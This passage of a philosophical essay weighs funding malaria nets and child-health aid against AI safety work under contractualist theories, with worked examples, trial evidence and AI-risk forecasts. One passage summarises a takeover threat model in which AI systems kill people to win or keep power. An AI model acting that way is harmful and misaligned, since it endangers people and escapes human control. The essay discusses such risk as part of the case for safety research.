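Jonas, another invented child, is two, like Akello, but lives in Zurich, where there is no malaria. A donor who buys nets for Akello's village helps her but not Jonas, while a donor who pays for safety work helps both children. Someone who compares people's claims one at a time has to decide whose claim is stronger, and Akello's is harder to measure because she has a stake in both options.

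If Akello doesn't get the net, she benefits from the safety work instead, so her claim to the net is what she gains from it minus what she gains from the safety work. Jonas gains nothing from aid, so his claim to the safety work is his full gain from it.

In a footnote to *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) makes the same kind of subtraction for two vaccines against a virus that would otherwise kill a million children. One saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other leaves most children unharmed but can't save 1,000 of them. If the donor chooses the second vaccine, those 1,000 children lose a life with a paralysed leg, not a life in full health, so their complaint is weaker than it first looks. Neither Rüger nor Rethink Priorities applies this subtraction to aid and AI risk, though the calculation is simple.

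### Twice as much

Suppose both children would gain equally from safety work. Let *A* be Akello's gain from aid and *S* each child's gain from safety. Her claim to the net is *A* − *S*, and his claim to safety work is *S*. Hers is stronger when

*A* − *S* > *S*, or *A* > 2*S*.

So the net has to do more than twice as much for Akello as safety work would. In the earlier example, where the dangerous date was 18 years away and *q* was 10 per cent, the net added 4.9 months to her expected life. The table compares this gain with the effects of safety programmes of three invented sizes.

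| Reduction in *q* | Each child's gain from safety | Akello's claim | Jonas's claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 1.8 months | 3.1 months, for the net | 1.8 months, for safety work | Her claim is stronger |
| 0.7 points | 4.1 months | 0.8 months, for the net | 4.1 months, for safety work | His claim is stronger |
| 2 points | 11.8 months | 6.9 months, for safety work | 11.8 months, for safety work | They agree |

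If safety work lowers *q* by 0.7 points, Akello would still rather have the net. But choosing safety work would shorten her expected life by less than a month, while choosing the net would shorten Jonas's by four. Pairwise comparison therefore favours safety work, without adding different people's claims together. For these two children, Akello prefers the net but the comparison favours safety work whenever the reduction in *q* is between about 0.41 and 0.83 points.

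Subtracting Akello's gain from safety changes the donor's choice only between 0.41 and 0.83 points. A donor who ignored that gain would compare her full 4.9 months with Jonas's 4.1 and buy the net. Below 0.41 points, the donor buys the net with or without the subtraction, and above 0.83 points, Akello doesn't want the net.

Safety work partially dominates aid whatever its size, because it is at least as good as a net for everyone who lives where there is no malaria. At 0.3 points, this does little to decide between them, since Akello loses more than any of those people gains. At 0.7 points, billions of people do better with safety work, and it makes up for most of what Akello loses by going without the net. Partial dominance comes closest to deciding the matter here, but Akello still has an objection that has to be compared with Jonas's. At 2 points, everyone has better prospects with safety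 work, so it dominates aid fully, though only ex ante.

A real donor also has to consider people other than Akello, since pairwise comparison depends on the strongest claim on each side. If a child with a weak immune system would gain a full year from a net, her claim at 0.7 points is almost eight months, nearly twice Jonas's. The donor should then protect that child, which may cost very little, but that doesn't mean the donor should buy nets for the whole district.

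A contractualist who lets similar claims add up would reach a different answer at 0.3 points. Jonas's claim is more than half as strong as Akello's, so it is hard to dismiss as irrelevant, and many more children are in his position than in hers. The number of children on each side would stop mattering only if Akello's claim were far stronger than his.

### When Jonas has more to lose

Swiss children usually live longer than Ugandan ones. If Jonas would live to 84, he has 64 years to lose after the dangerous date, against Akello's 50. Her claim to the net is now stronger only if her gain from aid is larger than their combined gain from safety.

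Suppose safety work lowers *q* by 0.4 points. Akello gains 2.4 months from it, so her claim to the net is 2.5 months. Jonas gains 3.1 months from the safety work, so his claim is stronger. If he gained only 2.4 months, as she does, hers would be slightly stronger. Because he gains more than she does, his claim overtakes hers once the reduction in *q* reaches 0.36 points, rather than 0.41.

His 45-year-old father has only about 21 years to lose after the date. Akello would have a stronger claim than him until safety work lowered *q* by 0.58 points. But the donor can't limit the comparison to middle-aged bankers.

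The result becomes hard to accept if AI brings very long lives to Switzerland but not to Uganda. If Jonas could live for a thousand years after the date and Akello for fifty, his claim would overtake hers at a reduction of about 0.04 points. She would lose the net because she is poorer than he is. A contractualist could avoid this by giving more weight to the claims of people who are worse off, or less weight to years beyond an ordinary lifespan. If Jonas lives to 84, doubling the weight of Akello's claim raises the reduction at which his claim overtakes hers from 0.36 to 0.50 points.

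### Gains and losses within one life

The subtraction works only if a later benefit to Akello can make up for a greater risk to her now. Philosophers generally find such a trade-off easier to accept within one person's life than between different people.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, illustrate the difference with a parent of two who must move to either a city or a suburb. One child, Ann, is healthy, and the other, Ben, will soon have a serious disability. In the city, where Ben can get treatment, Ann's lifetime well-being would be 60 and Ben's 39. In the suburb, Ann's would be 70 and Ben's 30. The suburb has the higher total, but many people think the parent should choose the city for Ben's sake.

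Suppose instead that the parent has one child, Cathy, who has an even chance of turning out like Ann or like Ben. Her expected well-being is 50 in the suburb and 49.5 in the city. Otsuka and Voorhoeve point out that someone who cared only about Cathy's interests would choose the suburb. If she then develops the disability, nothing makes up for the treatment she misses. But Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012) argue in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* that the parent can weigh the good future against the bad one for Cathy's sake, because both are possible futures of hers, whereas if Ben goes without treatment, he does so for Ann's sake.

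Akello's position is like Cathy's when she compares the net with her own gain from safety, and like Ben's when the donor compares her with Jonas. At 2 points, the donor can tell Akello's mother that she chose safety work for Akello's sake. At 0.7 points she can't, because Akello would have been slightly better off with the net. The donor would have to say that Akello gave up a little so that Jonas could gain more.

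Johann Frick bases his version of ex ante contractualism on choices made for a single person. In his main example, as Rüger describes it, we must choose between two vaccines for a million children. The safe vaccine leaves every child with a paralysed leg, while the risky one gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. If a healthy life counts as 10, a life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the safe one. A guardian of one child would choose the risky vaccine. Frick thinks we should choose it for all million children, although about 1,000 will die, because we could tell each child that "we did what was in your own best interest".

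Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, also defends doing what is best in expectation for everybody. He reasons that we may act in one person's expected interests, and that dealing with a group may just be dealing with many individuals. If he and Frick are right, a donor may fund the two-point safety programme even though some of the children will die of malaria because they lack a net.

### When some children are certain to lose

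If the donor funds safety work instead of nets for a million children like Akello, malaria will kill about 6,500 whom the nets would have saved. The safety work will come too late to help them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* that a chance of a benefit doesn't compensate someone who never receives the benefit.

In their example, two boys, Adam and Bill, are going blind. A stranger called Teresa has one medicine that would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, a life worth 0.8 each. Another would give one boy perfect sight, worth 1, and leave the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each boy has an even chance of getting perfect sight, so the unequal medicine has a higher expected value for both, at 0.825. But Teresa, who cares about the worse-off boy, knows that she would reject it if she knew which boy would lose. Since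 she would reject it whichever boy it was, they conclude that she should reject it now.

They accept that this argument doesn't apply to a choice for one person alone, or to a group whose members all share the same fate. So the lack of compensation alone doesn't rule out Akello's subtraction. The problem arises because malaria kills some children and spares others, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect them all alike.

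A fully informed donor would sometimes choose the safety programme over nets. In the 2 outcomes in 100 where the programme prevents a catastrophe, most children gain 50 years from it, while a child saved by a net gains only 17, so pairwise comparison favours safety work. The donor can't know in advance what she would choose with full information, so she can't use Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument to decide between the two options.

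The objection is stronger if the donor learns only which children malaria will kill. A child whom a net would save has a claim to 63 expected years and would get nothing from safety work. Every other child has a claim to about one year. Pairwise comparison then requires the donor to fund nets, whichever children malaria would kill. It is hard to see why not knowing who they are should change her decision.

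Rüger illustrates this worry with a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either kill the one hostage whose box is ordinary glass or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker boxes will stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the people inside. Disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain kills whoever is in the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's theory allows Zeta to die. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should make any difference, and he thinks contractualists should adopt an amended ex post view.

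One reply is that Zeta is already in the weak box, while the mosquito that would kill Akello may not have hatched. Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for ignorance. This helps the donor only to the extent that chance will decide who dies of malaria, because some causes, such as a child's weak immunity or the swamp beside her house, are already settled.

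### Which child has the claim?

Akello's prospects also depend on how the donor describes her. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Anna Mahtani imagines a doctor who expects two patients, Alice and Belinda, and plans to give her only dose of medicine to whoever arrives first. Each woman has an even chance of a cure when the doctor refers to them by name. But when she refers to the same two women as "the first to arrive" and "the second to arrive", the first is certain of a cure and the second gets no medicine.

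A donor could likewise list the children of a district in the order in which malaria would kill them if they had no nets. She doesn't know which child is at the top, but that child has far more to gain from a net than from safety work. Under the strict test Mahtani prefers, an option is better in prospect for everyone only if it is better under every suitable way of identifying people. No safety programme, however large, passes that test against nets, because the child at the top of the list always does better with a net.

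Curran explains the ex post view in similar terms, as one that identifies people by what happens to them. In a large campaign, a net will almost certainly save some child's life. Her claim is worth about 63 years, with no gain from safety to subtract, because malaria would have killed her first. Jonas's claim at 2 points is still about a year. So on this view, the overlap hardly weakens the case for nets.

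Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, thinks both views fail. Against the ex ante view, he imagines a choice between saving Ted, a Californian, and saving 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so the view implies that we should save Ted, which Francis finds impossible to accept. Frick responds to such cases that ex ante claims are only one part of morality, and that the effects of our acts on people's well-being give us other reasons.

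Francis objects to the ex post view with a case in which Bill faces a one-in-100-million chance of death in a lottery. Preventing that risk is less important than preventing 99 million other people from breaking a finger. But if 99 million people face the same risk, someone will almost certainly die, and on the ex post view, stopping the lottery takes priority over preventing the broken fingers. Each person in the lottery has as much at stake as Bill had alone. Francis thinks that under a theory that respects people as separate, the assessment of each person's claim shouldn't depend on whether others have similar claims.

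Akello's case is similar. If the two-point safety programme competed only with a net for her, an ex post contractualist would probably favour the programme, because the net would be very unlikely to save anyone. If it competed with nets for a million children, the same contractualist would favour nets, even though Akello would gain 4.9 months from her net in both cases.

Francis himself proposes measuring claims by people's prospects, but treating even a small risk of death as relevant when weighed against a certain death. Given a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death from each of eight million New Yorkers, Francis would choose the New Yorkers, which saves 800 people on average. On this view, the claims of Jonas and everyone like him would count even against those of children we knew malaria would kill. The donor would have to add up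 the claims on each side, and the small gains from safety work could outweigh the children's claims because so many people share them.

### The donor's numbers and a mother's grief

Philosophers usually calculate a person's prospects from the decision-maker's probabilities. Suppose the donor thinks a safety programme will lower *q* by 0.7 points, while Akello's mother thinks 0.05 points is more likely. Akello's claim to a net is then worth less than a month of life by the donor's estimate, but more than four and a half months by her mother's.

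Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would not tell the donor to defer to the mother. They give little weight to a guardian's poorly informed preference, and they don't think a stranger who controls a resource has to use it as the people she helps would wish, though someone those people had appointed to look after their interests might have to. But experts disagree so much about AI that the donor may be no better informed than the mother. The donor also benefits from safety work herself, so a generous estimate of its effects strengthens her own claim while weakening Akello's. That is a good reason to ask someone else to check the estimate.

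Akello's mother also has a claim, because she would grieve if her daughter died. Safety work does little to spare her that grief, since an AI catastrophe would probably kill them both. Suppose she is 25 and would live to seventy, and that losing Akello would be as bad for her as dying. Akello's net is then worth about 3.3 months to her, and the 0.7-point programme is worth 2.3. The difference gives her a one-month claim to the net, which is still much weaker than Jonas's claim to safety work. Under pairwise comparison, her claim can't be added to Akello's. On a theory that allows some adding, grief would strengthen the case for nets, because a catastrophe would leave almost nobody to grieve, whereas a child who dies of malaria leaves a family behind.

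If the donor funds safety work and Akello dies of malaria, the donor may owe Akello's mother more than an explanation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of useful but risky activities should be compensated. A donor who doesn't buy nets may owe less, because she isn't exposing anyone to malaria in the way a driver exposes pedestrians to danger. But the ex ante justification is the same for a mother whose child died as for one whose child lived, and it seems wrong for the donor to have nothing more to offer the mother who lost her daughter.

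### People outside the overlap

Children who will die before safety work could help them are outside the overlap, though usually nobody can tell who they are. A child who already has severe malaria is an exception. Suppose she has a 50 per cent chance of dying and treatment would lower it to 5 per cent. If her future after recovery would be the same as Akello's, she would gain about 28 years from treatment and six months from the two-point safety programme. Subtracting the six months from the 28 years makes almost no difference to her claim.

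Such a child raises a conflict between saving the greater number and saving the people most at risk, which John (2014) discusses in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*. Ex ante contractualism favours those most at risk in many such cases, though John doubts that it can fit all our intuitions. For a donor, this view could mean paying for the sick child's treatment before funding nets or safety work.

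Akello's grandfather is also outside the overlap if the dangerous date is 18 years away and he has 12 years to live. His claim to treatment for tuberculosis, say, is not reduced. If the date were only five years away, he would stand to gain some years of life from safety work, and the donor would have to subtract that gain from his claim to treatment.

People born after the dangerous date are also outside the overlap. But Akello may have a sister next year, who could sleep under the same net and would face the same catastrophe later. Rethink Priorities points out that a man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs. Even with the parents fixed, any particular child has roughly a 1 in 700 quadrillion chance of existing. Judged by those odds, the sister has almost no claim to either option today, but if we think of her as the next baby born in the village,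 she is nearly certain to exist and will need a net within months.

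## How large the risk reductions are

Safety work had to lower *q* by about 0.4 percentage points for Jonas's claim to become stronger than Akello's. It is hard to say whether a donor could achieve that, because nobody has measured how much any sum of safety money lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, so every figure for that is an assumption. By contrast, researchers have tested bed nets, malaria medicine and antibiotics on hundreds of thousands of children.

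### How often young children die

In low- and middle-income countries, about 41 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five, compared with 5 in rich countries, according to World Bank figures in GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). Death rates also vary widely among poor countries. *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that in trial villages given a placebo instead of the antibiotic, the yearly death rate among children aged one month to five years was 27.5 per 1,000 in Niger, 9.6 in Malawi and 5.5 in Tanzania. At the Niger rate, about one child in eight would die between those ages, compared with about one in 37 at the Tanzania rate.

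Malaria causes about 15 per cent of deaths under five in Africa, according to *Comprehensive review of the evidence regarding the effectiveness of community–based primary health*. Its share is much higher in places like the DRC, so a bed net reduces a child's risk of death far more in some districts than in others.

### Nets and malaria medicine

A Cochrane review that pooled many trials found that nets cut child deaths from all causes by about 17 per cent. *Essential interventions for child health* reports that this saved 5.5 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 7.7). Over the two years that a net lasts, each child's risk of dying falls by about 1.1 percentage points.

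These results imply a death rate without nets of about 32 per 1,000 a year, higher than in any of the three countries above. In the parts of Niger where a later trial took place, the rate was about 14 per 1,000. If nets still cut deaths by 17 per cent there, a child's risk of dying over two years falls by just under half a percentage point. GiveWell's estimate for Uganda, 0.65 points, is between that figure and the one from the earlier results.

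Wilson (2011), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy and Safety*, pooled controlled trials of monthly preventive malaria treatment and found 82 per cent fewer cases of clinical malaria during the transmission season. The reduction in single trials ranged from 31 to 93 per cent. The results may not hold everywhere, because the twelve randomised studies that Thwing, Williamson and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* all took place in areas of the Sahel where malaria parasites strongly resistant to one of the main drugs were rare.

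The evidence on deaths is weaker. *Mass Azithromycin Distribution and Cause-Specific Mortality among Children Ages 1–59 Months Old* (Sié, Ouattara and colleagues, 2025) reports that randomised trials of the medicine have generally not shown an effect on deaths from all causes. There may still be an effect, because few children die even where many fall ill, so a trial has to be very large to detect a change in deaths. Estimates of lives saved therefore depend on a model. For one Nigerian example, GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) assumes that 70 per cent of malaria deaths happen in the high season and that the medicine cuts deaths by 46 per cent.

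GiveWell expected a grant in Burkina Faso to save 18,215 lives through 7.2 million seasonal courses. That works out to a 0.25 percentage point lower risk of death per child per season.

### An antibiotic for every child

The evidence that azithromycin prevents deaths is more direct, because researchers ran trials large enough to count them. The largest in Niger, AVENIR, ran from November 2020 to July 2023 and enrolled 3,000 communities. *Spillover of Azithromycin Mass Drug Administration and Child Survival* (Arzika, Amza and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Every six months, staff visited each household, recorded which children had died and gave the others a single dose. In one group of communities, all children aged 1 to 59 months received azithromycin. In another, only infants under twelve months did, and older children got a placebo. In the rest, every child got a placebo. Neither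 the families nor the staff giving the doses knew whether a dose was azithromycin or placebo.

Treating all the children lowered their death rate by 14 per cent, with a confidence interval of 7 to 22 per cent. The rate fell from 13.9 to 11.9 per 1,000 a year, so each year of treatment reduced the average child's risk of death by 0.2 percentage points. Treating only infants had no clear effect. *Azithromycin to Reduce Mortality* (2024), the main paper on the trial, reports a 6 per cent fall in infant deaths, with a confidence interval from an 8 per cent rise to a 19 per cent fall.

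Infants died at a rate of 18.5 per 1,000 a year in communities where older children were treated too, against 22.3 where only infants got the drug and 23.9 with the placebo. A likely explanation is that treated older children pass on fewer infections. Arzika and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the benefit for infants to the treatment of older children, though the interval runs from 27 to 99 per cent. So a donor can't buy most of this protection for one infant alone, just as a donor couldn't buy Akello her own protection from an AI catastrophe.

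Two other trials found no clear benefit from treating only infants. In Mali, where 149,201 infants received at least one dose of azithromycin or placebo, *Mass Azithromycin Provision for Infants in Mali and Survival* reports death rates of 11.9 per 1,000 with the placebo, 11.8 with treatment twice a year and 11.3 with treatment four times a year. In Burkina Faso, the recorded rates were 2.6 with the drug and 2.5 without it, according to *Integration of azithromycin mass administration to 1–11-month-old children*.

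This matters for at least one current grant. Coefficient Giving is paying $6.3 million to provide azithromycin to infants in Burkina Faso, and cites a fall of roughly 14 per cent in child deaths. That result came from treating all children under five. If the programme treats only infants, their deaths may fall by much less.

Mass treatment also promotes antibiotic resistance, which is why the WHO first recommended treating only infants. Niger, Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali now run large programmes for all children aged 1 to 59 months, according to *Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx*. If a treated child later needs an antibiotic that no longer works, she loses some of the benefit of the treatment.

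### Children known to be at higher risk

Health workers need only a scale to identify some of the children who are most likely to die. *Mass distribution of azithromycin and child mortality among underweight infants* (Peterson, Arzika and colleagues, 2025) compared infants in AVENIR by weight. In the placebo communities, 24 of every 1,000 infants died per year, compared with 47.5 of every 1,000 severely underweight infants. About one infant in ten was severely underweight.

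Where all the children got azithromycin, there were 6.2 fewer deaths per 1,000 infants a year overall and 11.2 fewer among the severely underweight. A severely underweight infant's annual risk of death therefore falls by about 1.1 percentage points, more than five times the reduction for the average child under five. The interval for these infants is wide, from 26 fewer deaths to 2 more, and the trial couldn't show that the drug works better for them. Peterson and colleagues advise against restricting treatment to underweight children, because treating everyone saves more lives.

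Age can matter as much as weight. In the earlier trial in Niger, mass azithromycin distribution reduced deaths by 5.0 per 1,000 a year among all children under five and by 11.7 among those aged one to five months, according to *Optimizing the Number of Child Deaths Averted with Mass Azithromycin Distribution*. Akello is two, so she is past the months when her risk of dying was highest.

### What it costs to save a life

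GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) gives the average costs of the programmes it funded from 2022 to 2024. The last column of the table shows each item's cost divided by the cost of saving a life.

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Cost per item | Lives saved per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | $5,500 | $6 per net | 1.1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 | $7 per child treated | 1.8 |
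| Vitamin A | $3,500 | $2 per child | 0.6 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | 32 |

The figure for nets looks low compared with the 0.65 points for a Ugandan child, partly because many people who sleep under nets are older and rarely die of malaria.

The figure for vaccination is much higher than the others. It implies that vaccines reduce risk by more than three percentage points for an infant who would otherwise have gone without them. But when a mother joins the programme, nobody knows whether she would have brought her baby to the clinic anyway. If, for illustration, one in five enrolled infants would otherwise have gone unvaccinated, the average reduction per enrolled infant is about 0.65 points, the same as a Ugandan child gets from a net.

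Saving a life with the next donation will probably cost more than the average. GiveWell illustrates this with a charity that spends its first $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and its next $2 million in safer areas, at $8,000. Coefficient Giving has lowered its standard as its budget has grown, and will now fund health programmes that save a year of healthy life for $100, twice what it would pay before. If new money goes to places with less malaria, each child who gets a net benefits less.

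### How likely AI is to kill her

Forecasters have answered several different questions about AI catastrophe, and few of their answers can be used directly as *q*. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The answers, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work, the figures for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

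A catastrophe that meets this definition could leave nine in ten people alive. If Akello's risk is the same as everyone else's, a 10 per cent chance of such a catastrophe gives her a 1 to 10 per cent chance of dying in it, depending on how many people it kills.

People who work on AI safety give higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the median of 59 answers was 25 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 per cent and all answers between 5 and 95 per cent. People who think the risk is tiny are unlikely to attend such a summit. The question also covers causes other than AI, and outcomes in which humanity loses control but nobody dies. One respondent put the probability of extinction alone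 below 10 per cent.

Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, have been far less worried about extinction. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for the median expert. Excluding seven people who answered zero, forecasts across both groups ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th. These forecasts are old by the standards of the field. But superforecasters do expect serious harm from AI. In 2026 their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for experts.

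| Who answered | What they forecast, by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026, if AI improves slowly | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI improves rapidly | The same | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |

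Akello's chance of dying from a loss of control depends on how many people would die if AI took over. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that about half of the people then alive would die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. AI systems might kill people to win or keep power, or as a by-product of enormous industrial growth. But keeping humans alive would take very little of their resources, so even a slight preference for doing so could save many people. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. One reader replied that there was at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AI would care about us even a little, which would make deaths much more likely.

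If the safety leaders' 25 per cent referred entirely to AI takeover, Greenblatt's guess would imply that Akello's chance of dying is about 12 per cent. So 10 per cent is a reasonable value of *q* for someone who broadly agrees with the safety leaders. It is at the very top of the range for the median AI expert and far too high for the 2022 superforecasters.

### When powerful AI might arrive

Forecasts of when AI will become very capable suggest how soon a catastrophe could happen, though they don't predict when AI will kill people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means an affordable system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical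 work in every mainly non-physical job. If the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The safety leaders' definition of AGI was AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs that existed in 2025, including physical work. Even so, their median forecast for its arrival was 2033. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was weak.

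The experts' date may be too late. They also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, and their median was a task that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

### What safety money might achieve

Anna Salamon gave an early estimate in a talk on the value of research into AI risk. On her figures, such research prevented deaths among living people about 10,000 times as cheaply as international aid. The estimate is now only of historical interest because the field, its budget and AI itself have all changed.

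A more recent way to guess is to assume that each doubling of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, which is the only input here that comes from a count. If each costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure), doubling the field for ten years would cost $2.2 billion. If *q* is 10 per cent and the doubling removes 5 per cent of it, everyone's risk falls by half a percentage point. At that rate, lowering risk by a full point would cost about $4.4 billion, or $2.2 billion if the doubling removes 10 per cent.

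More money might achieve less than this. Attendees at the February summit broadly agreed, in papers they wrote for it, that the field lacks talent more than funding. They also disagreed with the field's traditional focus on technical research. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research when asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, and it came tenth of fourteen. Advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States came near the top. It would be very hard to tell, even decades later, how much a campaign for better AI laws had lowered anyone's chance of dying.

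Some AI safety work could increase the risk. Research that makes AI systems easier to control can also make them easier to sell, which may speed up their development.

### How large a budget would have to be

Putting numbers into the model from the discussion of timing shows how much money safety work needs before it beats a net. Suppose *m* is 1 per cent, *a* is 0.6 percentage points, *q* is 10 per cent, *T* is 10 years and *L* is 50 years. The gain from aid is then

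0.006 × (10 + 0.9 × 50) = 0.33 years,

or about four months. For safety work, suppose that $1 billion removes one percentage point of risk, and that smaller sums remove proportionally less. This cost is purely illustrative. A gift of $100,000 then lowers *q* by one in a million, and the gain from safety is

0.99 × 0.000001 × 50 ≈ 0.00005 years,

or about 26 minutes. The net does roughly 6,700 times as much for her.

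She would do better from safety work only if the budget were above roughly $670 million. If Jonas would gain as many years from safety work as she would, and her own gain from it is subtracted from her claim to the net, her claim stops being the strongest at half that budget, roughly $330 million.

| Assumed cost of removing one point | Her gain from $100,000 of safety work | Her claim is no longer the strongest above | She does better from safety work above |
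|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 4.3 hours | $33 million | $67 million |
| $1 billion | 26 minutes | $330 million | $670 million |
| $10 billion | 2.6 minutes | $3.3 billion | $6.7 billion |

In every row, a donor with $100,000 does hundreds or thousands of times more for the child by giving her a net than by funding AI safety. St. Jules used different numbers and reached the same conclusion about small donations.

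For the largest funders, the answer depends on the row. GiveWell directed $427 million to all its programmes in 2025. In the middle row, a safety budget of that size would help Akello less than a net would, but Jonas would have a stronger claim to the budget than Akello would to the net. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 is above both thresholds in the middle row and below both in the bottom row.

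The estimate based on doubling the field gives thresholds of about $1.3 billion and $3.4 billion if each doubling removes 5 per cent of the risk. The second threshold is more than twice the first because each further doubling costs more and removes slightly less risk. If the dangerous date is 24 years away instead of ten, and Akello would still live to the same age, the thresholds in the middle row rise to about $475 million and $950 million.

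With these values for malaria and timing, a net does more for Akello than removing the entire risk of AI catastrophe if *q* is below about 0.7 per cent. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent as Akello's whole risk should therefore think that a net is better for her than any safety programme, whatever its budget. The experts' forecast for slow progress implies a *q* between 0.2 and 2 per cent, which includes values above and below 0.7 per cent.

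### Several treatments for one child

Combining several kinds of aid can also reduce a child's risk more than a net alone. Suppose a charity gives Akello a net and two years of seasonal malaria medicine, azithromycin and vitamin A. The figures above add up to a reduction of about 1.6 percentage points: 0.6 from the net, 0.5 from the malaria medicine, 0.4 from azithromycin and 0.1 from vitamin A. At GiveWell's average costs, everything except the azithromycin comes to about $24.

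The benefits probably don't add up in full, because two interventions can prevent the same death. Azithromycin reduced deaths from malaria in Niger, so it may prevent fewer deaths where children already take malaria medicine. *The role of seasonal malaria chemoprevention in the effect of azithromycin* reports that, in a trial in Burkina Faso, azithromycin cut deaths by 27 per cent in communities where fewer than 80 per cent of the target population received the seasonal medicine, but did not reduce them where coverage was higher. The estimate for the higher-coverage communities was very imprecise, so this is only weak evidence.

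Suppose, then, that the whole bundle lowers her risk by 1.2 points rather than 1.6. Azithromycin and vitamin A also protect against diseases other than malaria, so *m* must include those diseases too. An *m* of 3 per cent is close to the two-year death rate in the AVENIR placebo communities. The bundle now gives her eight months instead of four. If safety work costs $1 billion per point, she does better from safety work only above about $1.4 billion, and her claim stops being the strongest at about $680 million.

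The thresholds are higher still for an infant who would otherwise get no vaccines. If she has a 6 per cent chance of dying young and vaccination lowers it by 3.2 percentage points, she gains about 21 months of life expectancy. Safety work would have to cost more than $3.7 billion to give her the same gain.

Pairwise comparison gives priority to the person with the most to gain, so a contractualist who favours aid has a reason to give several treatments to the children at greatest risk before giving one net each to many more. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible would do that only if the extra treatments cost no more per life saved than the nets.
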